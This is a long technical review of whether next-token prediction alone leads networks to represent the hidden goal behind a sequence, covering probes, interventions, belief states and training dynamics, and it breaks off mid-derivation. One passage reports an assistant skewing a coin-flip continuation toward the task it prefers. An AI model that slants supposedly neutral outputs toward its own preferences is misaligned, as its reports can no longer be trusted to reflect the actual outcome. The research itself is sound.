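# Whether next-token prediction alone can produce internal representations of an implicit task goal

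## What is being asked: prediction, representation and three meanings of "goal"

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers build one by running huge amounts of writing through a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and changing those numbers to improve the predictions. People write for a purpose, such as winning an argument, finishing a proof or selling a bicycle, but often the text never states it. The question is whether training on prediction can still cause a network to form an internal record of that purpose. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as prediction, as a record, and especially as a goal.

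### Prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In experiments with games or simulated agents, a token can also be a move or an action.

Suppose a shopping list begins "flour, eggs, butter, sugar" and the next item is "candles". (Treat each item as one token.) From the first four items the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability $p$ that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and calculates $-\log p$. If "candles" had a probability of 0.02, the loss on that token is about 3.9, using natural logarithms. If it had 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. The next-token loss is the average over all $T$ tokens:

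$$L(\theta)=-\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_T}{T},\qquad p_t=p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{1:t-1}$ for all the tokens before it, so $p_t$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that came at position $t$. Some papers use the sum instead of the average, but the same parameters minimise both on a fixed set of data. After each batch of text, the training program makes a small change to the parameters, calculated to lower the loss. The formula has no term for birthdays or bakers, and any internal arrangement that raises the probability of "candles" lowers the loss equally well.

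Most current language models are transformers. For each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts out as a stored vector for the token itself, and every layer of the network reads it and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

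$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The second part (MLP, a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" might start with traces of both sport and animals, then lose the animal traces because "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token. Any effect the four groceries have on the prediction of "candles" therefore passes through these vectors, and researchers can record or overwrite any of them.

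### Base models and post-training

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in existing text. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, followed by training towards answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

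The border between the two is not sharp, because supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to predict tokens. It differs in its data, which are dialogues that developers choose to demonstrate the behaviour they want. Papers also draw the line in different places, so the interpretation of a result about a "base model" depends on the data used to train it. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of openly released models, lists three stages of base training, all before any fine-tuning. Describing the same models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples as part of the "shared base".

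### How to test for a representation

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects many shopping lists whose occasion is known (a birthday, a barbecue, an ordinary week), runs them through the network and saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at some layer after the fourth item. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict the occasion from a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, without changing the network's own parameters. If the classifier also succeeds on lists it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information about the occasion in an easily readable form.

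The question here is how easily the information can be read, since it was in the list all along. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that someone could compute from the input. A linear probe can do less of that computation itself, but for the same reason its failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The information may sit at another layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

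A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information either. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Linear probes separated true from false statements at or near the maximum score in every model, yet several base models gave answers that did not reflect that information. Post-training corrected those answers. The probes also did well at telling human from AI-written German texts, but the models answered poorly, and post-training made their answers worse on average. So a probe can find a property in the activations that the model's behaviour does not show, and an assistant's answers are a poor guide to those of its base model. According to Barez and colleagues, one possible reason is that the information is left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it.

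To find out whether the network uses what a probe finds, researchers intervene. One method deletes the information. If $w$ is the direction along which the probe separates birthday lists from the rest, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and lets the computation run on. Does the probability of "candles" fall? Another method, activation patching, takes the relevant component from a run on a birthday list and puts it into a run on a barbecue list. If "candles" goes up and "charcoal" goes down, the network's predictions depend on that component. A null result after deletion is harder to read, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

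A probe can be informative even when an intervention has no reliable effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction produced a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but the same kind of intervention produced no reliable effect in BAGEL.

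Both kinds of test need controls, and for a claim about training the most important control is an untrained network. A transformer with random parameters already mixes the words of the list into its vectors, and a probe may be able to recover a good deal of information about them. Only the margin by which the trained network outperforms the random one is evidence of an effect of training. Barez and colleagues recommend such baselines and warn that a flexible enough mapping can make even a random network appear to implement any causal model the researcher has in mind.

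Shuffling catches a different error. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels, its accuracy on the real ones means little. When Laubrock shuffled the authorship labels, probe performance fell to chance, as it should. In their control tasks, Hewitt and Liang give each word type a random label and subtract the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real task (summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, 2026). A researcher can also move training items between lists at random and train a second network on the result, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the connection between a list and its occasion. The equivalent for interventions is a push of the same size in a random direction.

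Simple baselines often match or beat probes. Word counts are enough to guess that a text mentioning flour, eggs, butter and sugar is about baking. On short chat messages, Laubrock's word-frequency classifier reached a sensitivity of 1.73 (where 0 is chance), against a median of 1.35 for the probes. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used a small symbolic world to look for traces of the path that a model was about to reject. The probe's accuracy on matched pairs was 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline with access only to the text and the model's choice. A follow-up experiment ran into another problem, because a probe that can identify the chosen path can infer the rejected one by elimination, even if the activations contain no separate trace of it.

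### Stated goals, hidden goals and the model's own

If a shopping list is headed "For Ana's birthday cake", its goal is stated. A probe that finds "birthday" in the activations of a model reading the list may have found little more than a copy of the heading. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation by giving the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with the goal square marked and asking it to navigate there. This set-up is good for studying how a model handles a goal once it has one, but it cannot show whether the model would have worked out the goal unaided.

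Without the heading, the goal is hidden. The cake still explains why these items appear together, but none of them mentions it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built an unusually clean example of a hidden goal in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks on records of simulated agents that visit coloured locations in a set order. The records contain observations and actions but no rewards, goal labels or task descriptions, so the only clue to where an agent is heading is how it moves.

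The task behind a set of worked examples is also a hidden goal, as are the unspoken aims of a character in a story. (Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others theory of mind.) Ordinary prose often mixes stated and hidden goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a story, continued by a base model, in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he is pursuing himself. The first sentence states Linda's wish but not what David will do about it, so the model has to supply his response.

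The model's own goal would be a separate thing, an aim of the network itself. For example, the network might favour parties and so put "candles" on every shopping list, regardless of who was shopping or why. A high probability for "candles" on Ana's list is not evidence of such an aim, because a good predictor would just as readily put "charcoal" on a barbecue list.

Marks and colleagues report a test that comes closer. They wrote text in the user's voice in which a coin flip decides between a task that the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and they stopped the text just before the result. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically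 stayed near 50%, so the bias came with post-training.

Whether to call it a goal is a separate question, and Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. Behaviour alone is ambiguous. When they left a useless key in the grid, their agent picked it up in 17% of runs, which might reflect a goal, a habit learned from texts about games, or an error.

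### The question, and what "alone" means

Suppose a network is trained only to lower next-token loss on sequences that someone produced while pursuing a goal $g$, and that the sequences never state $g$. Can a simple probe read $g$ from the network's activations better than it could from an untrained network or from the visible tokens? And does changing those activations shift the predictions towards what someone with a different goal would do next? Some philosophers require more than this before they call something a representation. One clear case in a small network would be enough to show that training *can* produce such activations. How often this happens in large language models, and how coherent the result is, needs separate evidence.

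"Alone" excludes any training signal beyond the sequences themselves. It rules out rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an environment returning after each action in reinforcement learning. It also rules out dialogues that developers selected to teach a model to follow instructions, even though the loss on them may look the same. The network can't be given goal labels either, but researchers may still use labels to fit a probe, because those labels don't affect the network's parameters.

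Even "next-token prediction alone" includes two important factors, the architecture and the data. A transformer can carry information forward from any earlier position without having to learn how. The data comes from people or agents acting with a purpose, and Kobayashi and colleagues compare pretraining to imitation learning in which the demonstrators' goals and mental states are unobserved. If shoppers filled their lists at random, the lists would not reflect any occasion that a model could infer.

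Web text also gives more direct evidence of goals than that comparison implies. People sometimes write "for Ana's birthday" above a shopping list. A model's training data probably includes many goals stated beside the behaviour they explain, so the model could learn the connection there and then apply it to lists without a heading. That still counts as next-token prediction alone, but it is an easier problem than the one Kobayashi and colleagues set their networks.

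## Theory: why good prediction requires information about hidden causes

If a goal shaped a sequence, information about that goal will often help predict how the sequence continues, and so lower the next-token loss. Researchers have turned this idea into an argument with specific premises, and some have used it to derive what a trained network's activations should look like.

### The argument

Suppose that some shopping lists come from people planning a birthday and the rest from people planning a barbecue, and that a network sees them all in one heap, without labels. Let $g$ stand for the hidden source of a list, which could be an occasion, a task, an author or a goal. The probability of the next item is then

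$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_g p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},g)\;p(g\mid x_{1:t})$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the list so far. The first factor is the probability that a shopper with goal $g$ picks this item next. The second is the posterior probability of $g$, meaning its probability in the light of the list so far, and Bayes' rule gives it as

$$p(g\mid x_{1:t})\;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},g)$$

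Suppose the items so far make a birthday 90% likely and a barbecue 10% likely, and the next item is "candles" on 30% of such birthday lists and 1% of such barbecue lists. The probability of "candles" is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.27. The average next-token loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so a network with the lowest possible loss outputs the corresponding weighted average for every list.

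The rest of the argument concerns the inside of the network. A transformer computes its prediction from the final vector at the current position, which acts as a summary of the context. If two contexts call for different predictions but produce the same summary, the output stage has to treat them alike, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out. The paper separates what the summary loses from the error of the output stage. In standard notation, with $S_t$ for the summary and $r$ for the network's prediction,

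$$\text{excess loss}=I(X_{t+1};X_{1:t}\mid S_t)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid S_t)\,\|\,r(\cdot\mid S_t)\big)$$

The first term is the information about the next token that was in the context but is missing from the summary. The second measures how far the output stage's probabilities are from the best ones it could give with that summary. Neither term can be negative, so if a network's loss is close to the minimum, its summary is missing very little, on average, of the context's information about the next token.

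To predict well, the network needs only the part of the posterior that affects its predictions. This is a weaker conclusion than "the network must represent the goal". If people buy exactly the same things for birthdays and christenings, the network can predict just as well without distinguishing the two.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made an informal version of the argument famous in two interviews in March 2023. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that to predict the next token well, a network has to understand the reality that gave rise to it. He thought that the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind people's behaviour "could be deduced from next-token prediction". The other interview was with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes Sutskever as saying that the network learns "some representation of the process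 that produced the text". In his best-known example, from the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the network has to predict the criminal's name when the detective announces it on the last page of a detective novel.

Predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel depends on a hidden cause, but predicting it correctly can reduce the average loss very little. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects. Identifying the culprit reduces the loss on a single token by three bits (the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2), which lowers the average loss over the novel by 0.00003 bits per token. A network could predict the other 99,999 tokens very well without representing who committed the crime.

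*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), the notes to a lecture for mathematicians, gives a current version of the argument. Williamson hides one symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook. A mathematician who sees only the paragraph can guess that the symbol names a point, but to be nearly certain which point, the reader has to know some geometry and have read the previous page. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The formulas above support only the weaker claim that information from the previous page has reached the prediction in a usable form. His conclusion also depends heavily on the words "very good", because most tokens in a textbook are much easier to predict than that one.

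### An agent and two doors

The following example shows what a predictor gains by inferring a goal, and why it may not need anything we would call a goal. An agent in a long corridor with a door at each end chooses a door by tossing a fair coin. At each step, it moves toward that door with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. A network receives only the steps, each recorded as right or left.

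A predictor that doesn't use past steps gives each direction probability 0.5 and loses 1 bit per step. After one step to the right, the posterior probability that the right-hand door is the goal is 0.9. The chance of another right step is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a predictor that uses this probability has an expected loss of 0.68 bits. After two right steps, the posterior is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, the chance of a third is 0.89, and the expected loss is 0.50 bits. A predictor given the correct door would still have an expected loss of 0.47 bits from the randomness in the agent's steps.

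Ignoring the past adds 0.53 bits of prediction loss at every step, for as long as the agent walks. Having to infer the door adds much less, at most 1 bit over the entire walk, because the choice between two equally likely doors contains only 1 bit of information. On average, the first three steps already account for 0.86 of that bit.

Does the predictor have to represent the door? Let $d$ be the number of right steps minus the number of left steps. Each right step multiplies the odds on the right-hand door by 9 and each left step divides them by 9, so the odds are $9^d$ to 1, and

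$$p(\text{right next})=0.1+0.8\cdot\frac{9^d}{1+9^d}$$

The predictor needs only the running count $d$. A network that keeps this count, and contains nothing else we could call a goal, will predict as well as any predictor that has seen the same steps.

The usual tests don't distinguish the two descriptions. The log-odds of the door are $d \log 9$, so a linear probe for them would work perfectly on a network that only counts. An intervention would also give the same result under either description, because pushing the count up changes the predictions exactly as a stronger belief in the right-hand door would. The data don't distinguish them either. A second agent that has no door in mind, but steps right with the probability the formula gives for how far it has come, would produce walks with exactly the same statistics as those of the agent with a goal.

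The two predictors differ only when the world changes. For example, a wall might block the corridor, with a way round it that begins with three left steps whichever door the agent wants. After two right steps, the agent meets the wall and takes the three left steps. The count is now −1, so the counting predictor gives odds of 9 to 1 for the left-hand door and a probability of 0.18 for a right step next. For a predictor that represents both the goal and the wall, the three left steps don't change the odds, because an agent heading for either door would have taken them with the same probability. The odds stay at 81 to 1 for the right-hand door, and once the detour is over, this predictor gives a right step a probability of 0.89.

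This test is fair only if the network has had some chance to learn what walls do. If some of the training walks include walls, the bare count predicts badly there, and the network can lower its loss by learning something closer to a goal. A researcher can then test the network on a new arrangement of walls. The data of Kobayashi and colleagues, whose agents visit coloured locations in a set order, are already harder to predict by counting, because an agent's next direction depends on which locations it has reached.

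### Authors and tasks as hidden causes

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the argument to people who write. He used a standard model of agency, in which a person forms an intention based on their beliefs and desires and then acts on it. When the action is writing, the training data contain only the resulting text, but a good predictor still has to infer the intention, beliefs and desires behind it. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Its author probably holds other odd beliefs about vegetables, which a good predictor should take into account when continuing the text. He claims that the language models of the time sometimes inferred approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influenced the text the models produced.

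Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. Authors of type A believe one set of propositions, authors of type B believe another, and authors of type O believe everything in both. Each article has a single author, who lists propositions they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of length ten, with no mention of their authors, and used them to train a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a vector forward as its memory. A linear probe on that vector at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the network's initial state to the average for type A, in 89% of cases it produced propositions that a type A author would believe.

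The 98% accuracy may be the best any reader could achieve. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition. An O author will then draw the first five propositions from a single set one time in sixteen, and nobody could distinguish that article from one by an A or B author. Since a third of authors are type O, the best possible accuracy is about 98%. The example is therefore a clear case of a network inferring something about an author that isn't stated in any token, though it infers a list of beliefs, not a purpose.

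Andreas also discusses a result from real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single number in its memory vector that predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that number at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. An intention to praise or criticise is closer to a goal than a list of beliefs is, but it is also easy to infer, because reviewers use words such as "great" and "awful". His samples of longer stories, including one in which a physicist correctly predicts the result of an experiment, are less relevant to next-token training alone because they come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

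The hidden cause can also be a task. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", although nobody has told it to name nationalities. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from its input while its parameters stay the same. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained it with the same weighted average as above. In their account each training document has a hidden "concept" $\theta$, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, and the model has to infer the concept in order to continue the document:

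$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

There is a complication. In a biography "German" might lead to an occupation, but in the prompt it leads to Mahatma Gandhi, so the prompt is a very unlikely document under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can work anyway. Each example contains evidence for the right concept $\theta^*$, and each jump between examples adds some misleading noise. If for every wrong concept $\theta$ the evidence outweighs the noise,

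$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

then the weight of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. Here $k$ is the number of tokens in an example, $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how differently the two concepts predict the $j$-th of them, and the terms on the right bound the noise from the start of an example and from the separator before it. The proof takes for granted that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly and that the right concept is among those in the training data.

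Xie and colleagues then trained transformers and recurrent networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text, generated from five such concepts. The networks learned in context, and did better with more or longer examples. They failed to learn in context when trained on only one concept, or on random transitions, which contain every pair of neighbouring tokens but no concepts. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as one would expect if it works by Bayesian inference, which is limited to the hypotheses it starts with. This limits how far the argument applies to unfamiliar goals.

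Their results also show that the loss doesn't determine how well a network infers a task. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 12 and 16 layers reached the same validation loss, 1.33, but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%. A recurrent network with a slightly higher loss of 1.35 reached 96%. Prompts like those used to measure in-context accuracy hardly ever occur in the training text, so handling them badly barely raises a network's loss.

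*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) keeps this framework, in which a model learns a space of concepts in pretraining and a prompt shifts probability among them. The paper uses it to connect in-context learning with steering, where a researcher changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations directly. Both this paper and the account of Xie and colleagues describe how outputs depend on inputs. A network can behave like a Bayesian without representing a probability for each concept in its activations, so finding out whether it does requires examining the activations.

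### Belief states

The door, the author and the task all stay fixed while the sequence runs. Many hidden things change along the way, such as the stage that a cook has reached in a recipe. A hidden Markov model is the standard mathematical description. It is a machine with a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities for each combination. An observer who knows the machine perfectly still has to work out which state it is in. The observer's probabilities for the states make up the belief state, a row of numbers $\eta$ that changes with every new token $x$:

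$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the corridor, the two hidden states are the two doors, and the agent never switches between them. A right step multiplies the first probability by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, so (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.9, 0.1) after normalization, as before.

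Belief states matter because they can differ even when they give the same probabilities for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle, so the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the sequences become "010", which must be followed by 0, and "100", which must be followed by 1. A predictor that had treated "01" and "10" as the same, because both give the same next-token probabilities, could not tell which digit comes next.

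To predict well throughout a sequence, then, an observer has to keep every distinction that could matter later. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) states the requirement in general form. A summary $b_t$ of the past is a belief state if, for every (bounded) quantity $f$ that depends on the future tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T})\mid b_t]=\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T})\mid X_{1:t}]$$

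Someone who has the summary gains nothing by going back to the full history. The running count in the corridor and the posterior over doors both meet this condition.

In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield worked out the smallest summary of the past that allows optimal prediction. They put two pasts in the same class if both lead to the same probabilities for everything that could follow. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes these classes, called causal states, as the states of the smallest optimal predictor, since any other predictor that does as well must store at least as much information. The name "causal" is slightly misleading, because many different machines can generate the same sequences, and the theory identifies classes of pasts, not the mechanism that produced the data.

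The theory applies directly to recurrent networks, because everything such a network retains from the past must fit in the vector it carries forward. At the lowest possible loss, this vector must contain all the past information that helps predict the future. Transformers can access earlier positions, so they could recompute this information instead of storing it. Shai and colleagues therefore treated the claim that transformers also store this information as a hypothesis, which they tested.

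They generated sequences from a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on these sequences (four layers, according to their blog post of the same title) and looked for the best linear map from its 64-number residual stream to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

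Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because its belief states and next-token probabilities have much the same geometry, and a network has to compute those probabilities anyway. A second process, which separates the two, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer of this process passes through 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them ($R^2=0.95$), while the distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. Training on the next token had thus led the network to represent differences between states that affect only later tokens.

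The researchers found this record only when they combined the activations of all layers. That agrees with the theory, because the last layer can drop any distinction that isn't needed to predict the next token, but combining layers also gives the linear map many more numbers to work with. They did not test whether the network updates its belief states by anything like the formula above. Their evidence is a probing result for very small systems, with three to five hidden states and at most three tokens.

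### Many hidden causes at once

Real text has far more than five hidden states. The writer of a shopping list has an occasion, a budget, a diet and a number of guests, and each combination of these is a separate state. With $N$ hidden factors of three states each, a belief state over all combinations takes $3^N-1$ numbers. If the network can keep a separate belief about each factor, it needs only $2N$ numbers.

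Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns the full belief state or the factored version. They ran five small processes side by side and replaced each combination of outputs with one arbitrary token, so the tokens didn't show that they had five parts. The vocabulary had 433 tokens, including a start marker. The full belief state takes up 242 dimensions, and the factored version takes up 10. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations, but by the end it took only 11. The beliefs about the different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so changing one would barely disturb the others. A larger network, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

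The factored version loses no information only if each token can update the belief about every factor separately. Some tokens break this condition by making the factors depend on each other. For example, champagne on a shopping list suggests either a wedding or a rich shopper, so if the next item rules out a wedding, the shopper is more likely to be rich. Shai and colleagues created this kind of dependence by replacing some tokens with random ones. The networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made their predictions less accurate than they could have been. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the factored form throughout training.

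A hidden goal could well have its own directions in the residual stream, where a linear probe would find it, even in a network that has to track many other things. But a network may keep a simplified set of beliefs even when a more accurate set would lower the loss. In these processes, the belief about each factor corresponds exactly to a prediction of that factor's next output, so the experiment tests only how the network arranges the information. It gives no further evidence that networks represent more than they need to predict the next token.

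### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the corridor example. Networks are trained on simulated walkers that move left, right, up or down on a grid and must be at a certain endpoint after exactly 20 moves. One walker always returns to its starting point. Another has two possible endpoints, four squares to the left and four to the right, and picks one at random without revealing it. A third returns to its starting point but must avoid obstacles. The networks are given up to eight moves and predict the next.

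For the walker with two possible endpoints, the endpoint is clearly a hidden goal. Yet the posterior probability of each endpoint depends only on the walker's position and the number of moves it has made, not on its route. By the paper's formula, a walker two squares to the right of its start after two moves is 5.6 times as likely to be heading for the right-hand endpoint as for the left. If it is on the same square after eight moves, it is 13 times as likely. Position and time are enough to calculate these probabilities, just as the running count is enough in the corridor.

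The transformers had one or two layers and predicted as well as possible. The researchers found that the first attention layer gives about equal weight to every move so far. Each move contributes a vector for its direction, with left opposite to right and up opposite to down, so the average of these vectors is the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. Three numbers (the two coordinates divided by time, and the logarithm of time) accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in the activations at this stage.

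The researchers then compared networks trained on different walkers, using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. After the first attention layer, most pairs scored between 0.95 and 0.97, about as high as two networks trained on the same walker. The first stage is therefore nearly the same whether the endpoint is hidden or always the same, and it works as a map rather than an estimate of the endpoint. Later layers turn the map into probabilities for the next move, and uncertainty about the endpoint has to enter only in those layers.

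The obstacles allowed a check similar to the one with 36 belief states. The researchers placed them so that on three squares the walker could only go up or down, with the same probabilities on each, although its prospects after that differed. The networks' activations still distinguished the three squares. But the study did not test the networks in a changed world, so it has no equivalent of the wall in the corridor. Its transformers show that a network can predict goal-directed movement perfectly by tracking position and time and later doing some arithmetic.

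The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. Most reached nearly the same loss, and probes could also read the position and time from their activations. But the three numbers accounted for only 48 to 79% of the variation in those activations, and the networks had no separate stage that looked like a map. Networks with quite different internal arrangements can evidently make the same predictions.

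### What the theory leaves open

A theorem about prediction can establish which information a model must have, but not what form that information takes. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose parameters Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves the three-bit process perfectly, but it does not represent the belief states linearly. Their own result is therefore about what training tends to produce.

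The transformer's ability to look back at earlier tokens further weakens the prediction that it will form compact belief states. According to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), this ability leaves the network with no built-in pressure to compress the past into one summary. To supply that pressure, the paper adds a second training objective that requires the network to predict its own next internal vector. This method, which comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, goes beyond next-token prediction alone. There would be less reason to add it if ordinary training reliably produced compact belief states.

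The theorems also apply to the best possible predictor, and real networks fall short of that. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) divides the shortfall into four parts, from limited memory, rounding, too little data and an architecture that can't express the best predictor. Any of these leaves room for shortcuts. In the corridor, a predictor that uses only the last step, and predicts that the agent will repeat it with probability 0.82, has a loss of 0.68 bits per step. That is 60% of the benefit of knowing the door, and the predictor gets it without adding up any evidence. Using the last two steps would give 77%. A network with little capacity or little data might well stop there. Whether training takes it further depends on how gradients build up features that add up evidence, which the theory doesn't describe.

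Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model would therefore have to compress it, and the theory does not yet predict what information the compression would keep. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for traces of belief states in large pretrained models by searching their activations for groups of features that form the shapes the theory predicts. Because a group can have the right shape by accident, the study also checked whether a group's features helped to predict later text and whether changing them altered the output as expected. One group passed both checks, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

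## How training builds features that the next token does not need

The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on the three-bit process represented histories differently even when they called for the same next token, if they called for different later ones. The loss at each position scores only the next token, so it is not obvious why training would produce this distinction. The same question applies to goals. The occasion for a shopping list may not affect whether "butter" follows "eggs", but it may strongly affect what appears three items later.

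### Three routes for the training signal

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how these features arise by tracing how the losses on a sequence change the network's parameters. It separates three routes by which training can affect the contents of one vector, the residual stream $r$ at position $i$ after layer $k$.

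In direct learning, the training signal comes from predicting the next token. If representing the occasion at the token "eggs" helps predict that "butter" comes next, training strengthens whatever computes the occasion there.

In pre-caching, the training signal comes from later tokens. Attention lets later positions use earlier vectors, so if the prediction of "candles" depends on the vector at "eggs", training on the loss at "candles" changes the parameters to make that vector more useful for that prediction.

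Circuit sharing works without any signal passing through the vector at "eggs", because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position. If training builds a circuit to compute the occasion because this is required to predict the token after "sugar", the same circuit also runs at "eggs".

To write this down, let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Let $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ be the same loss with $r$ treated as a constant when the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the part that passes through $r$:

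$$\nabla L_{\text{direct}}=\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}}=\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{shared}}=\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$$

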